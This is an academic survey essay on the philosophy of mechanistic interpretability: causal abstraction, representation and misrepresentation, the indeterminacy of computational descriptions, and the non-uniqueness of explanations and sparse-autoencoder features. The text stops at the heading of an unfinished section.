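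A known algorithm solves these problems by working out how the words in the two sentences are related, then the phrases, and finally the whole sentences. For each step of the algorithm and each candidate location, the researchers tried swaps between all million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples that the model had answered correctly. For nearly every step, they found a location in BERT where the swaps worked throughout a substantial subset of the examples. The subsets were much smaller for the older network. Probes detected information about the relation between two noun phrases at almost every location tested, though only a few locations used it.

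This is decent evidence that BERT partly follows the algorithm, with two reservations. The researchers chose each subset because the swaps worked in it, so the results don't show what BERT does with the remaining examples. They had also trained BERT on the right answers for the individual phrases, and without this extra training its accuracy fell to about 55%. A model's use of intermediate steps is less surprising when it has been trained to solve each of them. Still, the training didn't specify where BERT should store those results or that it should combine them when judging a whole sentence.

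A trained network often spreads each variable over many neurons that also encode other information, so no group of neurons matches the variable. Researchers found no matching groups in a network trained on the task with the two pairs of objects, but Geiger, Harding and Icard report that rotating the axes of a layer was enough to reveal the algorithm. A rotation describes the same activations by their positions along new directions, each a mixture of the original neurons. Researchers can then swap the positions along some of these directions without changing the others.

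Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore say that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network after some permitted redescription of its activations. Most researchers permit only linear redescriptions, such as rotations. If every redescription were permitted, nearly every network would implement nearly every algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this consequence. Researchers could in principle use even a very contrived redescription to control the network, and Geiger, Harding and Icard think this is enough for implementation. But they deny that every true claim about implementation is a good explanation.

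A good explanation should also help us predict what happens with new inputs. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes or two faces are the same, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she uses the general algorithm, she should be able to judge whether two arrows are the same too. If she can't, whatever state she used for the faces does not represent sameness in general. Similarly, Huang and colleagues successfully predicted how language models would handle new variants of a task, using variables they had located with linear redescriptions.

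Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that causal role alone is not enough to explain behaviour that nobody has observed yet. We also need to know how the system learns, and the best description depends partly on what we want to explain. This concedes a lot to both rival views. Causal structure still determines which algorithms a network implements, but not which of them we should cite when explaining what it does.

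### Whether a network contains its own explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more confident that there is one explanation to find. They argue that a network that does well on new data contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They call this the ur-explanation, the ideal account of how the network uses its learned structures to compute its outputs. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts match the network's activations at each layer. Matching the outputs alone is not enough, because a different algorithm could produce the same outputs.

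Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a well-known defence of scientific theories, that the success of physics would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They argue that neural networks' very accurate predictions about new cases would also be a miracle if nothing inside the networks corresponded to the structure of the world. They then apply the same reasoning to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation predicts a network's activations layer by layer, and interventions confirm what those activations represent, they think it would be an extraordinary coincidence for it not to roughly match the ur-explanation. They also conclude that each network has only one ur-explanation.

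The argument is a convincing answer to the suspicion that interpretability researchers are making up stories. But it doesn't support the claim that only one account is correct, because two different accounts could both predict the activations well without either success being a miracle. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without having to decide which is the real level of mechanism, and they choose a level based on what they want to know.

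Defining faithfulness as a match to a network's activations causes another difficulty, because the closest match is a complete record of the network's arithmetic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider this record uninformative and want a shorter account in terms of the concepts the network has learned. But a shorter account is usually less accurate, and they accept that how much accuracy to give up depends on the researcher's goals. They also accept that the best explanation depends on which concepts the researcher already understands. So the explanation depends partly on the researcher, even if everything in it comes from the network.

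### From computation to content

If a location in the adding network passes every test for carrying $x + y$, does its state *mean* nine after the network has read 4 and 5? Many philosophers think that an inner state gets its meaning from its causal role, that is, from what produces it and what it produces. Geiger, Harding and Icard apply this to the child comparing pairs. If the inputs to her reasoning already represent two faces, and the output represents the answer, then a state in the right place between them means that the faces have the same expression. They quote Dennett's 1978 remark that the content of a state must be "a function of its function in the system", though he disagrees with the causal view about what fixes that function.

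This method uses the meanings of a network's inputs and outputs to interpret its internal states. Geiger, Harding and Icard explicitly assume that the inputs and outputs already have meaning. The adding network would have the same causal structure whether its inputs stood for prices or for goals in three football matches. The method can show that a state carries the sum of the first two inputs, but not what those inputs are about.

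Error is harder to account for. Suppose the adding network has a small flaw and stores 14 instead of 15 when $x$ is 7 and $y$ is 8. We would naturally say that it adds but sometimes gets the answer wrong. But we can compare the network with two algorithms. The first adds $x$ and $y$. The second does the same, except that it gives 14 for 7 and 8 in that order. If researchers run every possible interchange intervention, the saved state comes from an input beginning with 7 and 8 in 1% of the trials. Addition therefore scores 99%, and the second algorithm scores 100%. By the strict definition, the network implements the second algorithm and makes no mistakes. This is the disjunction problem again, with "adds, or gives 14 for 7 and 8" in place of "fly or pellet".

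Geiger, Harding and Icard recognise the problem. They say misrepresentation seems to require favouring some algorithms over others that may match the network more accurately, and they suggest two grounds for doing so. First, a larger system might treat the odd answer as an error and tend to correct it, which would make addition the ideal the network moves towards. This would supply a standard, but the standard would come from how the system learns, much as teleosemantics says, and a network with frozen weights has no such tendency. Second, addition is simpler and may predict more. Simplicity is a good reason to describe the network as adding but, as with the noisy bar codes in *Real Patterns*, an exception to a simple description is not automatically a mistake.

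### Harding's three criteria

Before working on that paper, Harding proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input, and a way to test each one (*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, 2023).

*Information.* The activations must carry information about the property. Researchers test this by checking whether a probe for the property succeeds on inputs it was not trained on.

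*Use.* The network must use this information to perform its task. Researchers test this by removing the information and checking whether the output gets worse. They can't see how the later layers read the activations, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. Removing the information should make every plausible probe for the property less certain and barely change the predictions of probes for other properties. The output must also get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model is given "the man with the children" and assigns a probability of 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If it was using the information that the subject is singular, removing that information should move both probabilities closer to 50%. If the model instead assigns 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", the prediction may be worse, but the model still treats the subject as singular.

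*Misrepresentation.* The activations must be able to misrepresent the property. To test this, researchers start from one of the model's failures. Harding imagines that BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone suspects this is because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researchers would change the activations so that the probes classify the word as a noun, again changing nothing else. If BERT then becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

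Harding presents these as ideal tests that real experiments can only approximate, because nobody can train a probe for every other property that a change might disturb. She also allows that if two properties are so closely correlated that researchers cannot change one without changing the other, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

The tests for use and misrepresentation both depend on whether the output gets better or worse, so they need a standard for good outputs. Harding defines a task as a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. She stipulates the task to avoid the question of whether a model's states have meaning independently of human interpretation. She notes that her notion of a task can serve as a task function in Shea's theory.

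Dennett would ask what makes this the model's task. Suppose a publisher uses the same BERT model to flag sentences that hurried readers are likely to stumble over, which may well include "John danced waltzes across the room." Changing the activations so that the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun would then make the output worse, and by Harding's test the original activations would not misrepresent anything. Every weight, activation and causal connection is the same as before. Only the purpose has changed, as it did when the coin tester was moved to Panama. One could reasonably object that "waltzes" is still a noun, so the state is false but useful, but this assumes that the state is about parts of speech and not about what trips up readers.

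Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt Harding's criteria but change the last test. They take information about a property from one input, insert it while the model processes another input that lacks the property, and check whether the model becomes more likely to treat the second input as having it. This test shows that the state has a predictable effect without needing a measure of good outputs. However, they describe the result as the model "mistaking" one thing for another, which brings back the standard they left out. They also exclude explanations in terms of purpose from mechanistic interpretability, which leaves them little basis for explaining why it is a mistake.

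Some writers would drop the misrepresentation criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves, so a test for whether something is a representation need not mention misrepresentation. It also objects that a general account of representation should not depend on a choice of task. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes requirements for attributing beliefs to language models, calls the criterion redundant for its own purposes because its requirements already include accuracy, and anything that can be accurate can presumably also be inaccurate. Researchers who only want to find out which information a model uses probably don't need a separate test for misrepresentation. But anyone who says that the Arabic script feature raised a false alarm is relying on a standard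 of correctness, even if their criteria don't include one.

### Egan's view that everyday content is a gloss

Frances Egan accepts that a mechanism can fix what a system computes, but denies that it fixes everyday content such as "edge", "face" or "Arabic script". In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014) and her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), she distinguishes this everyday content from mathematical content. Mathematical content, the inputs and outputs of the function a mechanism computes, is an essential part of a computational theory. Everyday content belongs to what she calls a gloss, an informal commentary that connects the theory to what we wanted it to explain.

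One of her main examples is David Marr's theory of early vision. According to Marr, an early stage of the visual system computes

$$\nabla^2 G * I$$

$I$ is the intensity of light at each point of the image, $G$ is a bell-shaped function that smooths out small variations, the star stands for applying $G$ across the image, and $\nabla^2$ measures how the rate of change changes. Points where the result crosses zero tend to mark the edges of objects, so psychologists call the mechanism an edge detector. But edges do not appear in the formula. If the same mechanism were part of an ear, it would compute the same function of sound. If sudden changes in light nearly always came from shadows, it would do the same calculation, but we would probably call it a shadow detector.

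Egan thinks scientists identify a mechanism by its mathematical description, because that description applies in any surroundings. The gloss is still useful, because a formula about light intensities does not obviously explain how people see objects until someone points out that, in our world, sharp changes in light usually come from the edges of things. By labelling the mechanism an edge detector, the gloss also lets us say that it makes a mistake when it responds to a shadow, even though it calculates correctly.

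Her other main reason is that attempts to find an objective basis for everyday content have not produced the contents that scientists attribute. Causes, correlations and selection histories all tend to leave several candidates, as they do for the frog, and scientists choose among these according to what they are explaining. Someone studying the frog's eye has good reason to say "small, dark, moving thing", as does someone studying how frogs survive to say "food". If both are glosses, neither has to be wrong, and the same could be true of the rival labels for the Arabic script feature.

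Egan agrees with Dennett that an interpreter's purposes help determine what a state is about, but she gives the interpreter a smaller role. Dennett thinks we find out what a device is doing by asking what it would be good for, whereas Egan thinks the mechanism determines which function it computes and the interpreter's purposes matter only after that function is fixed.

The main reply comes from philosophers such as Shea and Neander, who think that content has a real explanatory role. Suppose the adding network is part of a supermarket till. Its arithmetic explains why it outputs 15 when given 4, 5 and 6, but not why customers pay the right amount. That also depends on the inputs matching the prices of the goods and on the stored sum matching the price of the first two items. These matches would hold even if nobody had ever offered a gloss. According to the reply, a state's content is the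 relation to the world that explains the system's success, so researchers can discover it and be wrong about it.

Egan can accept all of these facts. She already includes facts about the normal environment in a complete explanation, and she denies only that they make one description *the* meaning of the state. Her answer works well for the frog, where both candidates help to explain why snapping succeeds. It works less well when an experiment can separate the candidates, as Iwan Williams's proposed test of real geography against word statistics might. If the test favored geography, "geography" would be the better label for reasons independent of anyone's explanatory interests. Egan could still say that the experiment had found which relation the model exploits, and that calling this relation "content" adds only a name. But the name also adds a standard of error, and on her view that standard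 comes from the gloss.

Her position also requires that the mechanism alone determine the mathematical function. If the same causal structure can equally well compute two functions, the choice between them may be a gloss too.

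## Whether one causal structure allows several computational descriptions

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any object performs almost any computation. Suppose a simple machine goes through the states A, B, A, B while a rock warming in the sun goes through four different physical states. If "A" stands for the rock's first or third state and "B" for its second or fourth, then the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him had so many moving molecules that some pattern in them must match the word processor WordStar.

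David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a computation also specifies what would have happened with other inputs, which relabelling the rock's actual history does not do. He found the condition about other inputs too weak on its own, because an object with a clock, a dial and a record of its inputs could meet it. So he also required each part of the computation to correspond to a distinct part of the object, with the same causal relations between the parts, a requirement that rules out the rock but not a network with the right weights. Geiger and colleagues developed their account of causal abstraction partly to make this idea precise.

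### One neuron, two logic gates

Chalmers's reply leaves unsolved a smaller problem, which philosophers call the indeterminacy of computation. Oron Shagrir, and later Nir Fresco, Jack Copeland and Marty Wolf, have written about it at length. For example, an artificial neuron might have two inputs, $a$ and $b$, that are each 0 (inactive) or 1 (active), and an output of $\max(0, a+b-1)$. The neuron is then active only when both inputs are.

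| First input | Second input | Neuron | If active means true | If inactive means true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | inactive | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| inactive | active | inactive | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| active | inactive | inactive | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| active | active | active | true, true → true | false, false → false |

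The neuron computes AND if active means true, and OR if inactive means true. Both descriptions are right about every possible input, so neither Chalmers's condition nor interventions can distinguish them. Forcing an input to be active only moves the neuron to another row of the same table.

Even if we label this neuron's two inputs and its output separately, we can get only eight of the sixteen possible truth tables for two inputs. In each of the eight, one row's output differs from the other three. XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true, is not among them because it is true in two rows and false in two.

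Connecting the neuron to others doesn't determine which description is correct, because we can swap the meanings of active and inactive for every neuron in the network. This turns every AND into an OR and vice versa, but the two descriptions still imply the same effects for every intervention.

Only the network's connections to the outside world constrain the labels. Suppose engineers install the neuron in a bank vault, where an active input means that a manager has turned a key and an active output releases the bolt. The vault opens only if both managers turn their keys, so the neuron computes AND. Now suppose they install an identical neuron in a fire alarm, where an active input means that a sensor detects no smoke and an active output keeps the bell silent. The bell rings if either sensor detects smoke, so OR is the natural description.

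Someone who thinks that causal structure fixes computation can answer that the keys, sensors and bell are part of a larger causal structure. This is a good answer, because once we include them, nobody disputes when the bell rings, and "it rings if either sensor detects smoke" makes the same claim as "it stays silent if neither does". Choosing between the two descriptions then matters about as much as choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius. But the computation no longer depends on the network alone, so two copies of the same weights can compute different things in different surroundings.

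Egan could say that the mathematical function here is $\max(0, a+b-1)$ and that "AND" and "OR" are both glosses on it. This reply works for a network in software, where the activations are already numbers, but a chip has only voltages, and someone has to decide which number each voltage stands for.

In Shagrir's best-known example, the computational description depends on where we draw the line between values. He uses voltages, but the example also works with a neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes AND if only 2 counts as true, and OR if 1 does too. The inputs keep the same labels in both cases, so the difference doesn't come from swapping true and false. The surrounding network often determines which description is better. If the next neuron responds only to values above 1.5, then 1 has the same effect as 0, and AND is the better description.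 If one later neuron responds to values above 1.5 and another to values above 0.5, both descriptions are correct, and each explains a different part of the network.

### Counting the explanations of very small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how many descriptions trained networks allow, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. They trained one network, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, to compute XOR. They then looked for explanations with the two methods researchers use on larger models.

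One way to explain a network is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux et al. (2025) tested every combination of neurons and connections in a network and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly when the rest of the network was deleted. For each circuit, they worked forward from the inputs, looking for logic gates that fitted each neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of about 536 complete interpretations, or 45,543 in total. This is an undercount, partly because they ignored the interpretations produced by swapping 0 and 1, which would let an AND gate be read as an OR gate.

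The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. They took two ways of computing XOR from simpler gates and searched for groups of neurons that could carry the intermediate results. They found 159 placements that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm.

Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

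Some of this excess comes from the rules of the search. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one small circuit. One neuron computes "not both" in the interpretations that put the cutoff between 0 and 1 at −0.003, and "neither" in those that put it at 0.321. Its activations evidently distinguish at least three cases (both inputs on, one on, and neither on), but the search allowed only two values per neuron. A description with three values would fit better than either gate.

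The 85 circuits are also less of a problem than they look, because several parts of a network may each be able to compute XOR alone. Similarly, if an aeroplane can fly on either of its two engines, "the left engine can keep it in the air" and "the right engine can keep it in the air" are both true. When researchers delete everything except one circuit and it still computes XOR, they learn what that circuit can do alone. To find out what each part contributes when the whole network is running, they need to intervene on the whole network.

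The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they passed that kind of test. But two binary inputs allow only four combinations, so there were only sixteen ordered pairs to swap between. A richer task gives wrong hypotheses more chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though it stopped falling significantly after four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

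Méloux and colleagues conclude that current standards in interpretability research do not guarantee a unique explanation of a network, and that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Researchers could accept several explanations as long as each helps to predict and control the network. Or they could set stricter standards, such as having to explain the whole network and justify whatever they leave out. Méloux and colleagues do not claim that large language models are as ambiguous as the small networks they studied, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why it would.

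### Aligning any algorithm with any network

These experiments used a strict rule that each variable of an algorithm must correspond to a group of neurons. At the other extreme, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) allows any reversible redescription of the activations in each layer. It proves that a network then implements every algorithm for the task it performs, as far as interchange interventions can show.

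The proof makes five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as all finite texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input. For each possible output, every layer must have some activations that would produce it. The network must have enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order. Finally, it must solve the task, so that its outputs match the algorithm's when nobody intervenes. These assumptions are fairly mild, although Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that some networks violate the second or third.

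If every input produces distinct activations, a complex enough map can identify the input from them, calculate the value of the algorithm's variable, and store it in a new coordinate. When researchers swap the value of that coordinate, the map has to translate the result back into activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Geiger and colleagues consider this a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's because it works even when the mapping has to respect causes and counterfactuals.

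Because a proof that an alignment map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, Sutter and colleagues trained such maps on the Pythia language models, a family of research models of different sizes. The task was to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person introduced. Changing that variable should change the answer to the other name.

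With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm matched perfectly in models of every size before any training, while their weights were still random. These models could not do the task, so the score could not be evidence of how they did it. The alignment map was a neural network of up to eight layers, and the researchers had trained it to make the swaps give the right results, so in effect the map had learned the task. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, the most complex maps similarly scored over 80% on a small network with random weights.

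They had one notable failure, with an algorithm for the comparison task that copies the first object and works out the answer in one further step. It scored about 50% with every kind of map, no better than guessing. They think their maps were not powerful enough to find the alignment.

Trained models did need simpler maps than untrained ones. The largest Pythia model they tested began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps of training. An eight-layer map worked almost perfectly from the start, but maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. By Millhouse's test for real patterns, the alignments with untrained models look doubtful. But someone still has to decide how much complexity is too much, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so, which is the dilemma their title refers to.

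### Where stricter rules come from

The most common response is to allow only linear maps, which makes sense because a neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so it can extract a linearly encoded variable in a single step. If only an eight-layer network can extract a variable, the model's next layer cannot. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that encodes one of an algorithm's variables non-linearly.

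But linear encoding is a hypothesis about each network, and it can be false. Csordás and colleagues found that small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols used a vector's direction to encode the symbol and its length to encode the symbol's position, which no linear map can separate. Researchers who allow only linear maps would miss this. They also cannot use those maps alone to test whether the encoding is linear, because they have already assumed it. Linear maps don't guarantee a unique answer either. Even the stricter method of matching variables to groups of neurons left 159 placements in the XOR network, and a redescription as simple as replacing $x$ with $1-x$ turns AND into OR.

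Another response is to require an alignment to work on new cases. Sutter and colleagues tried this by fitting a map to sentences with one set of names and testing it on sentences with other names. The map scored low, which is evidence that it had memorised the names it was fitted to. This evidence does not depend on the researchers' interests. New sentences with familiar names would not have exposed the problem, since the maps for untrained models also worked on those.

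Researchers still have to decide which new cases matter. They could try unusual names, other languages or sentences with three people, and a map that passes one of these tests may fail another. The interpreter chooses how widely an explanation should apply, but the network's behaviour determines whether it does.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this definition, the AND and OR descriptions of the AND/OR neuron are equivalent if the rules allow either labelling, because any network that computes AND under one labelling computes OR under the other. Neither description is then more correct. If the rules fix the meanings of the inputs and outputs, as in the vault, the descriptions are not equivalent and only one is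 correct.

Sun and Toneva also devised a test for whether two models work in the same way, which does not require describing how either one works. They create a variant of the first model by changing parts that do not affect the behaviour in question. Then they check whether the variant's activations are more similar to those of the first model or those of the second. They repeat this many times, with each model in turn as the parent. The score is 0 if every variant is closer to its parent than to the other model, and 1 if only half are. A score of 1 suggests that the models share an interpretation.

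They tried this on transformers they had built to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two relied on counting. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. They then compared Pythia models with two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on completing sentences with the right name. Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2.

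These results suggest that the test detects real differences, but it cannot replace the other restrictions. The definition works only after researchers have chosen a level of detail and a class of permitted maps. If they permit all maps, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues applies. To run the test, researchers must also know which parts of the model they can safely change, which depends on the circuit they have identified. If a model has many valid circuits, as the small XOR networks did, different researchers may change different parts and get different scores.

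### The dispute over group multiplication

Researchers have sometimes settled much of a disagreement by finding better evidence. One dispute concerned networks with one hidden layer, trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and doing any two in a row has the same effect as doing a single one. Mathematicians call this collection the group $S_5$ and call combining two rearrangements multiplication. The network receives two rearrangements, $a$ and $b$, and has to name their product, $ab$.

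The two papers that started the dispute are now mainly of historical interest. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, built their account on representations, which assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each rearrangement so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining rearrangements. They were interested in irreducible representations, the ones that do not split into smaller representations. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

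$$\mathrm{tr}\bigl(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\bigr)$$

Here $c^{-1}$ is the rearrangement that undoes $c$, and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when $c=ab$. The weights fitted this account closely. In one network, two irreducible representations explained 99.9% of the variance in the weights that encode the inputs.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no evidence that it multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number. They thought that most neurons checked something simpler, such as whether the combined rearrangement moves object 1 to place 5. The first rearrangement moves object 1 to some place, and the second moves whatever is in a certain place to place 5. If those two places are the same, object 1 ends up in place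 5. A neuron can check this by giving each place a different number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and subtracting one place's number from the other's. The result is zero only if the places match. With 25 such checks, one for each pairing of object and place, the network can identify the combined rearrangement.

The rearrangements that give a neuron the same number form a set called a coset. In the networks that Stander and colleagues trained, over 99% of neurons showed at least some concentration on cosets, and most showed it almost perfectly. Removing the neurons without this property did not change accuracy in 126 of 128 networks. They also tested their account's predictions by intervening on the networks. Accuracy fell to 0% when they reversed the sign of one input's contribution, but stayed at 100% when they reversed both. When they replaced the rule that turns negative numbers into zero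 with one that makes them positive, the network made its correct predictions with more confidence, as expected if its neurons need to distinguish zero from all other numbers.

These results seemed to favour cosets, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each account correctly described a property of individual neurons but did not fully explain how the neurons work together. In their own account, the network uses a finite set of points that the rearrangements shuffle. For $S_5$, the simplest such set has five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space. The network has neurons for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points, and their combined output is highest for the correct product. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's weights on an input fit this description if and only if they have both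 of the properties found earlier, one involving representations and the other involving cosets.

This also explained why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of $S_5$ much more often than another of the same dimension. The smallest suitable set has five points for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

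To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned them into programs that try to prove how accurate a network is. Each program uses an account to construct an idealised network and calculates how far the right answer's score is above the next highest. Then it calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must give the right answer. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of inputs would reveal its exact accuracy, so the proof is useful only if the account allows it to use less computation than that.

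They tried this on 100 networks. The coset account never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. But for roughly half the networks, it guaranteed almost nothing. In many of these, they found a specific departure from their account, such as missing neurons for some pairs of points.

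Wu and colleagues admit that a failed proof is weak evidence against an account, because they may have made overly pessimistic assumptions when turning the account into a program. They undermine the earlier evidence more directly by repeating Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network to which the coset account could not apply. The results went in the same direction, so the original results were not strong evidence for cosets. The rival accounts had looked equally good because the tests were too easy. Unlike the AND and OR descriptions of a single neuron, these accounts made different claims about how the network worked, and a harder test could distinguish between them.

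Since then, researchers have begun to explain why training produces such neurons. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any finite group, training almost always drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation. It also proves that the neuron's weights end up with the simplest possible matrix structure within that representation, which matches the form that Wu and colleagues had found. The proof assumes an idealised form of training on every pair of inputs, and neurons that square their input. The neurons in the networks from the original dispute did not square their input, so the proof does not settle how those networks work, but it makes the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues first noticed in the weights much less surprising.

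## Whether feature-finding methods arrive at the same features

The networks in the dispute over group multiplication were small enough for researchers to examine every neuron's weights. In language models, researchers have more often studied learned features, such as the Arabic script feature. If these features are real parts of the model with determinate meanings, and the method merely uncovers them, then anyone who repeats the search should find the same ones, even after changing details of the method that have nothing to do with the model.

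### Training a sparse autoencoder

To rewrite a model's activations $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few features, a sparse autoencoder first has to work out how active each feature should be. This is the job of its encoder:

$$\mathbf{f}=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $\mathbf{f}$ is the list of feature activations, $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ are learned during training, and $\sigma$ is a simple rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds the results.

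In the older version of the method, which produced the Arabic script dictionary, training reduces the rewriting error plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature activations. A newer version, TopK, has no such penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest feature activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. Neither version uses information about what a feature means or what the model later does with the activations.

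Researchers choose the number of features in the dictionary, the value of $\lambda$ or $k$, the layer of the model and the text to run the model on. They also need random starting values for the autoencoder's weights, which a computer generates from a number called the seed. Researchers may have good reasons for the other choices, but they never have a reason to prefer one seed to another.

### Same data, different seeds

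Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders on one layer of a small Pythia model, changing only the seed. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features, and both saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

The order of features within a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each feature with a different one in the other dictionary, making the average similarity as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder direction and its decoder direction both led to the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. That threshold allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, which is quite close in a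 space of 768 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles.

By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries of about 131,000 features for the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on the Pythia model. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no match in any of the other eight.

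Many of the unmatched features were hard to interpret, but some were clear. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its assigned partner in the other dictionary was an unrelated feature for short strings of letters inside longer words. So a researcher who trains only one autoencoder will probably miss some intelligible features.

Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their features, and longer training increased that proportion. Earlier studies found that dictionaries for GPT-2 shared over 90% of their features, but those studies used smaller dictionaries and the older penalty, which Paulo and Belrose also found to produce more consistent features. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a full list of the features a model "truly" uses.

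### Splitting, absorption and the size of the dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether some dictionary size gives a model's basic units, which would have to be unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2, with sizes from 768 to 98,304 features.

They took features from a larger dictionary and added them one at a time to a smaller one. Some made the smaller dictionary rebuild the activations less accurately, which showed that they duplicated something already there. Others made it more accurate, which showed that they supplied missing information. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary with 768 had nothing like it. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the smaller dictionary.

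Many of the others were finer versions of features in the smaller dictionary. This is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues had already found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, for letters, digits and encoded text.

Leask and colleagues also found features in larger dictionaries that seemed to combine several features from smaller ones. This matters because splitting would be harmless if larger dictionaries only added detail. To investigate, they trained another autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary. It expressed the direction for Albert Einstein as a sum of directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When they gave a language model the labels of a feature's components and asked which of five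 features they came from, it chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

This is good evidence that features in large dictionaries are not basic units, but weaker evidence that the components are basic, because they accounted for only 55% of the variation among the feature directions. Even if a direction resembles a sum of others, the model may not form it by adding them.

Chanin and colleagues identified a different problem, called absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words starting with L and another for the word "lion". The "lion" direction can include the information that the word starts with L, so the autoencoder can activate only the "lion" feature on that word and leave the general one inactive. The general feature then has an unexplained gap. The same thing may have happened to the Arabic script feature, which was inactive on the prefix "al-"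 exactly where another feature was active.

Absorption can make it look as if a model has made an error when it hasn't. If the "starts with L" feature doesn't activate on "lion", the information about the word's first letter is still in the model's activations, but the autoencoder has assigned it to a different feature. Before saying that a feature has misrepresented something, researchers need to rule out that the autoencoder created the apparent mistake.

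### Six features or nine

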